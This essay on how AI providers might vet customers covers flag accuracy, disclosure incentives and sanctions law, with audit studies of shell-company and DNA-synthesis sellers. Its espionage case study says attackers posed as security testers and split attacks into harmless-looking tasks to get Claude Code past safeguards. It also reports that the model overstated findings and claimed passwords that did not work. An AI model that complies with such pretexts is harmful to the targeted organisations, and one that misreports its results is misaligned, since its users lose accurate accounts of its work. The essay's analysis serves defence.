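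*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic added technical defences in October, including a limit on users' ability to change a conversation's history. By early December, OpenAI had reported disrupting an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

### Why most alarms are false

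A single company with a hidden owner leaves a much smaller pattern than distillation through thousands of fake accounts does. As with identity checks, honest customers also far outnumber the ones the provider is looking for.

Suppose a provider has 100,000 business accounts, of which 100 have hidden ties. Its screening software catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. An independent review then keeps 80% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones.

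| Stage | Accounts with hidden ties | Honest accounts | Share with hidden ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the software | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| Still flagged after the second review | 72 | About 100 | 42% |

If the provider automatically banned everyone the software flagged, it would cut off 22 honest businesses for every one with a hidden tie. The second review makes the flags much more accurate, but more than half of those that remain are still wrong. It also clears 18 accounts that do have hidden ties, on top of the ten the software missed.

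The provider should therefore contact the remaining 172 or so customers before banning any of them, unless the law requires it to act at once. That is few enough for an experienced reviewer to ask each one for an explanation and documents. In the meantime, the provider could lower a customer's usage limit or pause that customer's access to dangerous capabilities.

The second review removes wrong flags well only if it uses different evidence from the software. Suppose the software flags two companies because they share a payment card, and the reviewer only confirms that they share it. If such reviews kept half of the wrong flags instead of 5%, only about 7% of the remaining flags would be right.

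Automatic bans make more sense when a group already contains many bad accounts. If 200 of 1,000 accounts in a suspicious network were bad, the same software would flag 180 of them and 16 legitimate accounts, so 92% of its flags would be right. That accuracy could justify suspending a network of new accounts with false identities, but not a two-year-old software company whose traffic looks odd.

The US agencies also recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the outputs are less useful for training. This measure needs much stronger evidence than a single flag. If a provider used it after the first screen, 1,998 honest businesses would get worse answers without knowing why, so they couldn't appeal as they could a ban. A hospital might also act on an altered answer.

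### When to review a customer again

A provider can't repeat every check each month, so it should decide in advance which events call for a fresh review. Sensible triggers include:

- a new owner, director or major funder
- a new administrator, source of payment or country of use
- a sharp rise in volume, or use that no longer fits the customer's business
- a request for a more dangerous capability, fine-tuning or permission to serve outside customers
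- a change to a sanctions list or an ownership rule
- a credible warning from another company or a government.

NSA, CISA and FBI suggest watching for customers who use far more than their subscription would normally support, and for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage. Either pattern could prompt a review, though it would not prove anything. The days after a model release may also be a good time to look at bulk buyers, given how quickly MiniMax changed its traffic after one.

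The review should fit the event. If the Singapore company appoints a new director, the provider can screen the name and ask whether ownership has changed. If its usage triples, the provider can ask what product it has launched and try the product. Repeating the whole application would annoy honest customers and take reviewers away from harder cases.

Some changes don't produce any visible event, as when a customer's founders sell their shares, keep the same staff and don't tell the provider. Regular reviews help catch these changes, perhaps every year for customers in the enhanced tier and every three years for those in the verified tier. At each review, the provider can order a new company extract and ask the customer to confirm its earlier answers.

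A change in the rules can also affect a customer's status even if the customer hasn't changed. If the Affiliates Rule returns in January 2027, a provider that saved its customers' ownership charts, and not just its approval decisions, can search the charts for affected companies instead of asking every customer again.

### Monitoring and confidentiality

Zero data retention protects confidential material such as patient records, but it also protects customers who have something to hide.

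Anthropic says researchers linked to states of concern have abused zero data retention. It concluded that safe access to advanced biology capabilities requires both data retention and information about the customer's account and institution.

In one of its cases, an account with a randomly generated email address exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. It logged in through proxies also used by a banned group of accounts. The account turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was writing a grant application for research on live orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox.

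A provider could have noticed the volume and the shared proxies without storing any text, but a person or a program had to read what the customer wrote to discover the grant application. Metadata is therefore more useful for finding hidden resellers and coordinated accounts than for finding a hidden purpose.

Reading the text intrudes on innocent people's privacy. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also found that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had sent it conversations from their own users, who hadn't chosen to deal with Anthropic. These included names, email addresses and company data. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) reports that a researcher interviewed by *Scientific American* worried that providers couldn't catch the cleverer distillers without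 invading everyone's privacy.

A provider can partly resolve the conflict by keeping metadata for every customer, scanning text with software as it arrives, and storing only the exchanges that the software flags. It can delete those exchanges after a fixed period and record which employees read them. But this misses campaigns in which each request looks harmless, unless the software also keeps some record of repeated patterns.

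The provider can also reserve zero data retention for customers whose identity and ownership it has checked thoroughly, and for less dangerous capabilities. It could reasonably offer this to a law firm that uses a general model to review contracts, but not to a new company that wants a model to write exploits.

### Sharing warnings between providers

A distiller can divide its requests among several providers so that none of them sees the whole campaign. Fraudsters can also split their work among providers. Anthropic found a network of dating apps in which Claude played thousands of invented people, while models from other companies suggested replies for human workers and made profile pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies so that they could act too.

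Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation that breaks their terms, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Music Business Worldwide. Anthropic believes competition law makes sharing harder than it should be, and has asked Congress to help.

Competition law has a real purpose here. The three companies compete for the same customers, and many distillers want to build competing models. If the companies agreed on whom to refuse, they could shut out an honest startup mainly because it was a rival. Fortune (2026) observed that the line between illicit distillation and standard practice isn't always clear. The companies could also use meetings about distillation to exchange prices or customer lists.

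Providers are safer if they share facts but decide separately how to act on them. One provider could warn the others that a group of internet addresses had sent coordinated traffic, without naming the businesses involved or recommending a ban. US law already protects banks from civil liability when they share suspicions of money laundering or terrorist financing under set conditions. Congress could give AI companies a similarly narrow protection that covers sharing technical evidence but not sharing prices or agreeing to refuse a customer.

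Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful. In the example above, a provider that passed on every flag from its software would send its competitors the names of 1,998 honest businesses. If the competitors all acted on the list, a company could lose access to every leading model because its accountant used the same payment card for several clients. Worse, each provider might treat the others' bans as independent confirmation when all the bans came from the same flag.

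British banks also face this risk. Many of them use a database of suspected fraud run by Cifas, a non-profit organisation. Cifas bars its members from automatically refusing someone because of an entry. AI providers could adopt the same rule and attach the evidence, its source and an expiry date to each warning. A provider that later cleared a customer should have to tell everyone who received the warning.

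The provider should normally tell the customer about the warning as well, because the customer may be the only party that can explain the shared card. In a serious case, the provider may need to investigate first, since a distiller that learns of the warning can move to new accounts.

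## When a high-risk party does not declare its status

When a provider discovers a tie that a customer didn't disclose, it has to find out why the customer left it out. Suppose a Shanghai company publishes an annual report that lists the Singapore company with the $45,000 monthly bill as its subsidiary. The two founders may have lied when they said they owned the whole business, or they may have sold it last month without realising that they needed to tell the provider.

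### Reasons for not declaring

Some customers don't declare a tie because nobody asked. The hospital analyst who uses a security firm's tool may never see a form from the provider. Direct applicants may not be asked either. Anthropic tells organisations applying to its Cyber Verification Program to have their legal name, address and registration number ready, but the list doesn't include owners. Unless the form asks about owners, a firm could answer every question truthfully without mentioning its parent company. The provider should ask now and treat the answer as the customer's first declaration.

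Other customers don't know their own status. A founder who sold 15% of his firm to an investment fund may have no idea who put money into the fund. If he declares that his firm has no restricted owners, he may be wrong, but he isn't being dishonest. He needs time to ask the fund who its investors are, and the provider needs to know the fund's answer.

A customer may also decline to answer. A human rights group might refuse to name donors who live under an authoritarian government, because a leak could put them in prison. The provider shouldn't conclude that the group is hiding a restricted party, but it doesn't have to grant a dangerous capability without an answer.

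A false answer is the most serious case and the hardest to prove, because the provider has to show that the customer knew the truth. The provider's case is stronger if the question was specific, the customer held the relevant document, and the true answer would have led the provider to deny it access. The false answer was probably a mistake if the customer corrects it as soon as it sees the evidence, and probably deliberate if the customer changes its story each time.

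Finally, a declaration can be true when the customer makes it and false a year later. If the provider's terms require customers to report changes, as OpenAI's terms for biology access do, a customer that fails to report one is at fault. If they don't, the provider has the same problem as with a customer it never asked about its status.

The wording of the question affects how easily a provider can tell these cases apart. To answer "Are you a restricted party?", a customer must understand sanctions law and the provider's terms. A factual question, such as "Does any company with headquarters in these countries own shares in you, directly or through another company?", is easier for honest customers to answer correctly and makes it harder for dishonest ones to claim that they misunderstood.

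### When silence is informative

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a party's silence can reveal what it is withholding. Their examples involved sellers who know the quality of their products, but the argument also applies to customers who know who owns them.

Suppose five firms want the same access, and a restricted party owns 0% of the first, 10% of the second, 20% of the third, 30% of the fourth and 40% of the fifth. Each firm can prove its figure at no cost or say nothing, but it can't forge the proof. The provider prefers firms in which the restricted party owns less, and assumes that a silent firm has the average stake of all the silent firms.

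If no firm proves its figure, the average among the silent firms is 20%, so the firms with 0% and 10% gain by proving theirs. The average among the remaining three is then 30%, so the firm with 20% proves its figure too. That raises the average to 35%, so the firm with 30% does the same. Only the firm with 40% stays silent, and the provider can infer its figure from its silence.

The argument weakens when proof is expensive. Suppose 1,000 firms apply, ten of them have hidden ties, and certified ownership records cost €3,000. A fifth of the 990 honest firms decide that the extra access isn't worth €3,000. Those 198 firms stay silent, as do the ten with hidden ties. About 5% of the silent firms therefore have a hidden tie, compared with 1% of all applicants. That justifies a few more questions, but a provider that accused every silent firm would be wrong about 95% of the time.

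Privacy also keeps some parties from declaring their status. The human rights group could prove who its donors are at almost no cost, but it would still stay silent to protect their privacy.

The argument fails completely when firms can't prove their status, because a firm with a hidden tie can then deny it as easily as a firm without one. A company can prove who is on its share register, but it can't prove that those shareholders have no secret agreement with somebody else. If all ten firms with hidden ties tick "no" and the 198 firms that value their privacy leave the box blank, a provider that investigates only the blanks will find none of the hidden ties.

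If good forgeries are cheap to make, a picture of a document can't prove a fact about an applicant, because dishonest applicants can submit one too. The provider then has to check with whoever issued the document. In *North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake ID*, Lee (2025) reported that a suspected North Korean state-sponsored group used ChatGPT to create a fake military identity document for an attack in South Korea.

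A provider can learn more from an applicant's silence if it removes the honest reasons for staying silent. It could pay for the register extract, or accept a letter from an auditor who has seen the donors' names and confirms that none belongs to a restricted party. With such a letter, the human rights group could answer without exposing anyone. The provider should also ask every applicant in the same risk tier the same question, so that a blank can't mean the applicant never saw it.

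### When concealment pays

A customer with a tie to hide can compare what it expects from lying with what it would get by telling the truth. Let G be the value of full access, D the value of the access it would get if it declared the tie, L its loss if the provider catches it, and p the chance of that happening. If a customer that gets caught loses its access as well as L, concealment pays when

(1 − p)G − pL > D

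Rearranging gives p < (G − D) / (G + L). With G = 10, D = 2 and L = 5, the threshold is 8/15, so a party expects to gain more by concealing its status than by declaring it if the chance of getting caught is below about 53%. The table shows how the threshold changes with the loss and with the access offered to parties that declare.

| Loss if caught (L) | Declarers get nothing (D = 0) | Declarers get a little (D = 2) | Declarers get half (D = 5) |
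|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 27% | 17% |
| 5 | 67% | 53% | 33% |
| 0, beyond the law's reach | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The lower these thresholds are, the fewer liars a provider has to catch to make lying not worth the risk. Heavier penalties lower the threshold considerably for a firm with money and staff in the provider's country, but they have no effect on the threshold for a party beyond the law's reach, which loses only its access if caught. For that party, better treatment of those who declare honestly is the only change in the table that lowers the threshold.

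In the formula, a customer that gets caught loses everything it gained, which makes detection look more useful than it is. A customer that wants one working exploit can keep it after the provider closes the account. Suppose a customer that gets caught keeps half the value of full access, with D = 2. If L is 5, concealment is worthwhile when the chance of detection is below 80%, instead of 53%. If L is zero, concealment is worthwhile even when the provider is certain to catch the customer, since half of 10 is more than 2. Catching the customer in the first week may therefore matter more than making sure to catch it eventually.

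The chance of a penalty can also be much lower than the chance of losing an account, because a provider can ban an account without knowing who runs it, but a prosecutor has to identify the offender. Of 18 suspected overseas attacks on South Korean financial companies since 2024, 16 remain unsolved, according to The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026). If liars were also caught in only 2 of 18 cases (11%), L would have to exceed 62, more than six times the value of full access, for honesty to serve them as well as concealment.

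Real customers don't know p and may be too optimistic about it. The formula also leaves out customers who would tell the truth anyway, who are probably the majority. It is most useful for judging how a policy affects the small number who are considering lying.

### Should honest declarers get something?

Banning every customer that discloses a high-risk tie gives customers such as the Chinese-owned game studio in Singapore a reason to hide theirs. Anthropic could instead offer the studio a weaker model with a low usage limit and data retention. The studio would then have less to gain from getting someone else to open an account for it, and Anthropic would know whose traffic it was monitoring.

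A party under US blocking sanctions must be refused access even if it declares its status, whatever the provider prefers. For other parties, limited access may be enough. A competitor that wants to distil a general model doesn't need exploits, and could collect outputs slowly through several small accounts. A state can also compel a company under its control to cooperate, even if the company declares its owner honestly.

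These objections are convincing for blocked parties and known distillers, but weaker for a company whose only problem is a minority investor in Shanghai, or for a laboratory with one foreign grant. The law usually allows a provider to serve them, and a general model with standard safeguards gives them little they couldn't get from a competitor. A provider could publish in advance what such customers will get if they declare a tie. Otherwise they have to guess D, and nervous applicants may assume it is zero.

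Customers also need a reason to correct an old lie. A firm that hid an investor last year will keep hiding it if the penalty for confessing is the same as for getting caught. The provider could promise that anyone who corrects a declaration before an investigation starts will move to the limited tier instead of losing the account. But customers could lie now and plan to confess later if the provider repeated this offer every year, so it makes more sense to offer it once, when the provider introduces a new question.

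### The response, step by step

Suppose the provider has just read the annual report that lists the Singapore company as a subsidiary. If no sanctions apply and no attack is under way, it can work through these steps:

1. **Start from the lowest tier.** A customer that hasn't answered the ownership question should have only basic access. Anthropic's cyber programme works in a similar way, and applicants it rejects keep the generally available models.
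2. **Hold.** The provider approves no new capabilities, higher limits or extra accounts. It also stops the automatic deletion of the customer's records.
3. **Question.** It sends the company the relevant page of the annual report and asks for an explanation and a current shareholder list within, say, ten working days.
4. **Restrict.** If the answer is late or doesn't explain the page, the provider moves the company back to basic access with a low usage limit.
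5. **Close.** If the records confirm a tie that the terms forbid, the account has to go. A company that made an honest mistake might get 30 days to move its product to another model. A company that lied shouldn't.
6. **Preserve records.** The file should include the exact question, the answer, the evidence against it and the usage logs, and only a few employees should be able to open it.
7. **Review past use and linked accounts.** The provider looks at what the company obtained while its declaration was false, and at other accounts with the same owners, administrators or payment details.
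8. **Report where the law requires it.** A US company that freezes a blocked party's property must tell OFAC within ten business days. AI providers generally have no equivalent of a bank's duty to report suspicious customers, so most other reports are voluntary.
9. **Hear an appeal.** Someone who didn't make the decision should review it.

The seventh step needs patience, because first counts are often too low. When hackers stole data from KB Kookmin Bank in South Korea in 2026, the bank first said the breach affected 119 customers. The number later rose to 2,210, according to The Korea Times' *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree* (2026). A provider that stops after finding one bad account could underestimate the damage just as badly.

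The order changes in an emergency. If the company were using the model to break into a hospital, the provider should cut it off before asking about its shareholders. The order also changes if the Shanghai company turns out to be under US blocking sanctions and owns at least half of the Singapore company. The provider can't move a blocked customer to basic access while it decides what to do. It generally has to freeze any prepaid balance, and closing the account and refunding the money, even in good faith, could be a second violation.

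### What a fair appeal needs

In an appeal about a declaration, the reviewer has to decide separately whether the tie exists and whether the customer knew about it and hid it. The reviewer might find that the Singapore founders' company has the tie, but the founders could show that they sold their shares only last month. They still couldn't keep the account if the terms exclude the new owner, but the provider would have no reason to ban them from opening an account for their next company.

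The customer can't argue either question without knowing which fact counted against it. If the provider says only "You violated our terms", a founder can't tell that it has confused his company with another of the same name. The provider can usually identify the shareholding or register entry without explaining how it was found.

Anthropic's Safeguards team handles appeals against account bans, according to its identity verification page. In the cyber programme, Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

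A seven-day wait is fair to a testing firm that forgot to attach a certificate, but it makes L almost zero for an applicant who lied. A provider should therefore record whether it refused an applicant for weak evidence or for a false statement, and make those who gave false statements wait much longer.

Anthropic also doesn't let applicants edit or cancel an application after they submit it. This may stop people from adjusting their answers until they pass, but it prevents honest applicants from correcting mistakes. Allowing corrections while keeping the original answers on file would solve both problems, and the provider would learn something from who made them.

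### What the law adds

A false declaration is usually a breach of contract, which lets the provider end the service. The provider could also sue for damages, but it might struggle to show a loss, since the customer paid its bills. If the customer is a shell company, it may have no assets to pay a judgment. Contract law is therefore more useful for closing accounts than for deterring customers who are determined to lie.

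Fraud carries a heavier threat because it is a crime. A customer that lied about its owners might argue that it cheated nobody because it paid the full price. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). A painting contractor had won public contracts by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, and the Court held that prosecutors didn't need to show he meant to cause a financial loss. But federal fraud law protects money and property, and it is less certain that access to a hosted model counts as property. A case about downloaded model weights would probably be easier to prosecute.

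US sanctions law can apply to a foreign customer as well as to the provider, because it is illegal to cause someone else to violate the sanctions. In 2017 the Singapore company CSE Global and a subsidiary agreed to pay OFAC about $12 million. They had promised a bank that they wouldn't send transactions related to Iran through it, but the subsidiary then sent more than 100 of them, in US dollars. A foreign AI customer that hides a sanctioned owner could be in a similar position, especially if it needs dollars or has American clients.

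The provider's liability depends partly on what it knew. OFAC can penalise an honest mistake, but it treats a company that ignored warnings much more harshly. In 2025 it fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, $216 million for managing an investment for a sanctioned Russian billionaire. The firm dealt with the billionaire's nephew but knew whose money it was. The case is relevant to a provider dealing with a 24-year-old shareholder who can't explain where his money came from.

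Export law defines knowledge broadly to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and the government can infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. BIS warns exporters not to "self-blind". A sales manager who told his staff never to ask customers about Chinese investors would therefore make the company's position worse. BIS's older opinions say that remote use isn't an export. If they still hold, the knowledge rule matters most when a provider ships something, such as chips or a model's weights.

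A provider that finds its own violation has good reason to report it. OFAC generally starts from a penalty about half as large when a company reports a violation before the agency learns of it from someone else. Microsoft reported itself in the 2023 reseller case, and OFAC didn't consider its conduct egregious. It settled for about $3 million, when the legal maximum was about $405 million. GVA Capital didn't report itself and received the legal maximum in its own case.

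A provider can earn this credit even if the customer deceived it. But the provider has to know what happened, which is another reason to keep the customer's original declaration. Since March 2025, OFAC has required companies to keep records for ten years on transactions subject to its rules.

### Spies who posed as security testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

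The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. They also split the attacks into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic doesn't describe what they declared when they opened their accounts. They may have lied to the company too, or Anthropic may never have asked about their employer.

A false claim in a chat is much easier to make than a false declaration on a form, because the model can't telephone the security firm a user claims to work for. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal whom the company caught using Claude Code in attacks on at least 17 organisations. He had given it a file of standing instructions in which he claimed to test networks under official support contracts. A provider should give such a claim weight only if the provider's account records support it.

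Anthropic now asks firms that want Red Team Access for evidence of their work, and small firms usually need to have been registered for at least a year. A state could create a front company that met these requirements, but this would take a year and put people's names on record. The state could also recruit a real firm. The check would probably have delayed this group and might have led it to use another provider's model.

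The campaign also shows why quick detection matters, since the operators kept whatever they had stolen before they were banned. Anthropic eventually detected them through their sustained activity, then spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation. During that time it banned accounts as it found them and notified victims where appropriate. Banning accounts immediately was sensible while intrusions were under way, although the first bans could have prompted the operators to move their remaining work elsewhere.

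A state-sponsored group in China has little reason to fear an American court, so L was close to zero. The group gained less than it might have because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. But these errors won't help providers for long if models become more accurate.

### Workers with false identities

North Korean workers pose a different problem, because their requests to a model are usually harmless. They use false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies, and their salaries help fund the country's weapons programmes. The US cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike investigated more than 320 such cases in the year to June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *CrowdStrike report details scale of North Korea's use of AI*. Workers used AI to write applications, translate messages and do the work once hired. Many probably held three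 or four jobs at once.

Anthropic examined accounts linked to the scheme and found that 61% of the activity was ordinary work on the visible parts of websites and apps, and another 26% was general programming. A provider that checked only people seeking exploits would not have questioned these users. Anthropic found the accounts through public reports and information from partners, not through anything the workers declared.

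The same worker can go undeclared in two ways. He can open his own account under a borrowed name, which means he has answered falsely. Or he can use his employer's account, in which case the customer is a real American company that doesn't know whom it has hired. Closing that account would punish the victim, so the provider should warn the company, which can then remove the worker and check what he copied.

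D is zero here because US sanctions bar North Korea from nearly all services, so limited access can't make honesty attractive. Prosecutors can't reach most of the workers, but they can raise L for the people the scheme needs inside the United States to receive the company laptops and keep them online. In July 2025 a court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who had helped such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies, to eight and a half years in prison.

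CrowdStrike advises employers to run stricter background checks and to test during live interviews whether the face on the screen is real. Providers could run a similar live test when they verify an identity. It would catch some people using borrowed identities, but not a worker who persuades the passport's real owner to take the test for him.

### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

In late September 2026, an attacker began breaking into South Korean banks with the help of AI. CrowdStrike traced the attacks it studied to a single internet address, where the attacker had left a folder open to the public. A document in the folder led to a second server, in Hong Kong, that held the attacker's AI session histories. In one session, the user had asked the AI to write a CV presenting them as a security researcher and supplied personal details for it.

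The details pointed to a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province. CrowdStrike said they probably belonged to the attacker but that the evidence couldn't definitively identify him, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China*. A man who answered a call to a phone number in the report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026). The suspect has reportedly claimed that someone stole his identity, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI tool linked to Korean bank hacks halts public updates*.

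The Korean security firm Logpresso then linked the suspect's Telegram account to a Chinese group that floods websites with traffic for paying clients. But the firm warned that links between accounts don't prove who carried out the attacks, and it couldn't conclude that one person was responsible, according to The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group*.

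By 3 November, 37 financial institutions had reported 40 intrusions and the theft of about 473,000 records. Investigators hadn't established who was behind all the intrusions or whether the attackers always used the same tool, according to VietTimes' *Ngành tài chính Hàn Quốc bị tấn công mạng quy mô lớn*.

The main tool in the attacks that CrowdStrike studied was ARTEX, a free Chinese program that uses AI models to look for weaknesses in networks. It ran mostly on a DeepSeek model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the attacker also used Claude Code, in some sessions with models from Zhipu AI and xAI. Anyone could download ARTEX without declaring anything. Its developer has since stopped releasing it, citing misuse, but people who have copies can keep using them.

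Avis argues that an identity register for AI users would have done no better at finding the suspect, because investigators found him through files he had left exposed. CrowdStrike did get its lead from those files. A verified account might still have helped show whether the man on the phone was the user or a victim of identity theft, though it would have been weaker evidence if someone had stolen the account. Vetting is also meant to keep attackers away from dangerous capabilities, but it wouldn't have done so for tools that require no account.

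Providers shouldn't count on such carelessness, although this wasn't the only example. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that in June 2026, investigators following known attack servers found another open folder, which exposed an active campaign against government and financial systems in four countries.

The user wanted the CV to describe results from the hacking campaign, so someone vetting him might have taken it as evidence of real experience. Nobody has reported that he sent it to a provider. According to Anthropic, another attacker claimed to have earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. If that is true, he could have shown a provider genuine payments for finding flaws.

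In a separate South Korean case, police arrested seven people accused of using AI to hack some 90 organisations and steal 8.2 million records, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*. The police began investigating in June 2026, after a victim complained, and arrested the alleged ringleader on 15 October. He had worked on penetration testing, so he could have declared that experience truthfully. If the charges are true, the risk of prison didn't deter him, even though the group demanded only about $272,000 in total from 38 victims.

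## Testing whether vetting works

Suppose providers A and B each receive 1,000 applications for a model that writes exploits, and 20 of each provider's applicants would misuse it. A refuses 100 applicants, including five of the 20 who would misuse the model. B refuses 30, including 18 of its 20. A can report more than three times as many refusals as B, but it has admitted 15 people who would misuse the model, while B has admitted two.

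A provider that admits more bad customers will probably close more accounts later, because it has more of them to find. An outsider who sees a rise in closures can't tell whether detection has improved, more attackers have applied or the provider has become careless about whom it admits. To judge the vetting, the outsider needs to know how many bad applicants got through, but the provider can count only those it has noticed.

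Governments have the same trouble with money laundering. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman pointed out that counts of prosecutions and dirty money seized give little idea of how many violations go unnoticed. Reading the law doesn't help much either, since firms may not follow it, so the researchers tested firms by posing as customers.

### Asking for anonymous companies

Criminals often hide behind shell companies, which have no real business. International standards require countries to ensure that authorities can find out who owns such a company, but in practice this usually depends on whether the firm that set it up asked for identity documents.

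The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. (A later paper from the same project reports 7,146 emails.) In a typical email, the consultant said he wanted to set up a company to reduce his taxes and legal liability, stressed confidentiality, and asked which documents he would need.

The researchers varied how risky the consultant seemed. The low-risk consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden. Another came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. A third came from a country that people associate with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. A fourth offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers chose at random which firm got which email, so any consistent difference in the replies must come from the emails.

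Of the firms that replied, 22% asked for no identity documents, and 48% (including those 22%) didn't ask for the certified copies that the researchers counted as full compliance. The table shows results for the international sample, which included only a few American firms.

| Enquirer | Emails | No reply | Wanted no documents | Wanted certified documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 44.9% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
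| Corruption risk | 429 | 53.6% | 8.9% | 15.2% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58.1% | 5.4% | 15.3% |
| Offered to pay extra | 381 | 49.9% | 6.0% | 14.2% |

The figures in the last column fell as the customer's risk increased, when they should have risen if firms were checking riskier customers more carefully. Firms were about as likely to offer an anonymous company to the consultant with the corruption risk as to the low-risk one, though the terrorism risk deterred some firms.

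A firm that doesn't reply might be refusing a suspicious customer. To check, the researchers sent the firms that had never answered a message asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too, so most of the silence was not a response to suspicious customers.

Reminding firms of the international rules made little difference. In a separate American sample, mentioning that the tax authorities enforced the rules cut the share of approaches that led to an offer without documents from 11.1% to 7.6%. Despite their reputation, firms in tax havens were stricter than those in developed countries. A customer would have had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get one offer without documents, compared with about eight in developed countries.

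The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new rules on company ownership. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reported that the share of approaches that led to an offer without documents rose from 8.7% to 10%, the share that met the full standard fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, and refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The two rounds covered different sets of firms, so the apparent decline may not be real, but there is no sign of improvement.

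The researchers never bought a company in the main experiment, because signing legal papers in a false name would have been a crime. Some firms that promised not to ask for documents might still have asked for them before completing the sale. The researchers also destroyed the data identifying individual firms, which was fair to the firms but meant that nobody could tell a careless firm about its mistake.

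### Ordering DNA

DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order, and a skilled person could use some of it to build a dangerous virus. To test whether these companies check their customers, Edison, Toner and Esvelt ordered fragments related to the toxin ricin and the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies (*Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, 2026). Esvelt (2024) told the US Senate that the FBI had approved the orders.

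The buyer used a pseudonym, had no publications in molecular biology and gave the address of a non-profit with no laboratory. Each fragment was legal to sell and harmless by itself. The team designed the orders so that a company following US government guidance could recognise them. The guidance then advised the company to ask the biosafety officer at the customer's institution whether the research was legitimate.

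Thirty-six companies shipped, and only one of them asked for evidence of authorisation. It asked because of the ricin and sent the influenza fragments without comment.

Some weeks after law enforcement reportedly discussed the results with the companies, the team placed undisguised orders with eight American firms outside the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group. All eight shipped the orders without checking who the buyer was.

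The IGSC, to which 12 of the tested companies belonged, called the study misleading. It argued that its members had screened correctly and that the companies knew of a link between the orders and well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Such knowledge is hard to reconcile with the researchers' account of a pseudonym and an office without a laboratory. But if a company did recognise a reputable university behind an order, shipping it was less alarming.

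Several IGSC members told the researchers that they had noticed the sequences but shipped them because they were legal. Some feared that asking customers to prove their authorisation would send them to a less careful company. Edison and colleagues acknowledge that their test couldn't distinguish these companies from ones that missed the sequences. Better software would help companies that missed them, but those afraid to ask need a law that makes their competitors ask too.

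### Rules without tests

The IGSC required companies to demonstrate their screening when they joined but did not test them again afterwards, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests for DNA screening. A framework published the next year would have made federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from companies that declared their own compliance.

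The department hadn't produced the tests when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In May he also withdrew the framework and asked for a replacement by August. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged the government to have outsiders test how companies check both customers and sequences, rather than rely on companies' own declarations again.

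The replacement still hadn't appeared by June 2026, according to Epstein and colleagues. A Senate bill from January 2026 would require screening and customer checks from everyone who sells synthetic DNA in the United States, and the EU is considering a similar law. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* describes a later order in which a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome arrived at a coworking office "with zero questions". That is only one order, but it suggests the problem persists.

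Two examples are encouraging. After France publicised its rules on some DNA fragments in 2024, companies serving French researchers began adopting screening tools, including free ones they had previously turned down. In 2025, researchers from Microsoft and several other organisations showed that some screening software missed dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. They helped repair the software, and in a second test it flagged 97% of the dangerous orders.

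### What carries over to AI

Both experiments suggest that an outsider should judge a provider's vetting by how it treats applicants who seem ordinary, because written policies were a poor guide to what firms did. AI providers also face the commercial pressure the DNA companies described, since a penetration tester who finds one provider's questions tiresome can try another.

But there are only a few frontier providers. Findley, Nielson and Sharman could write to thousands of firms a couple of times each, whereas someone auditing OpenAI would have to send dozens of applicants to the same team, which might notice a pattern. Each test would also take up more of the provider's time. A firm needed three to five minutes to answer an email about shell companies, but a reviewer may spend hours on an application with certificates and client references.

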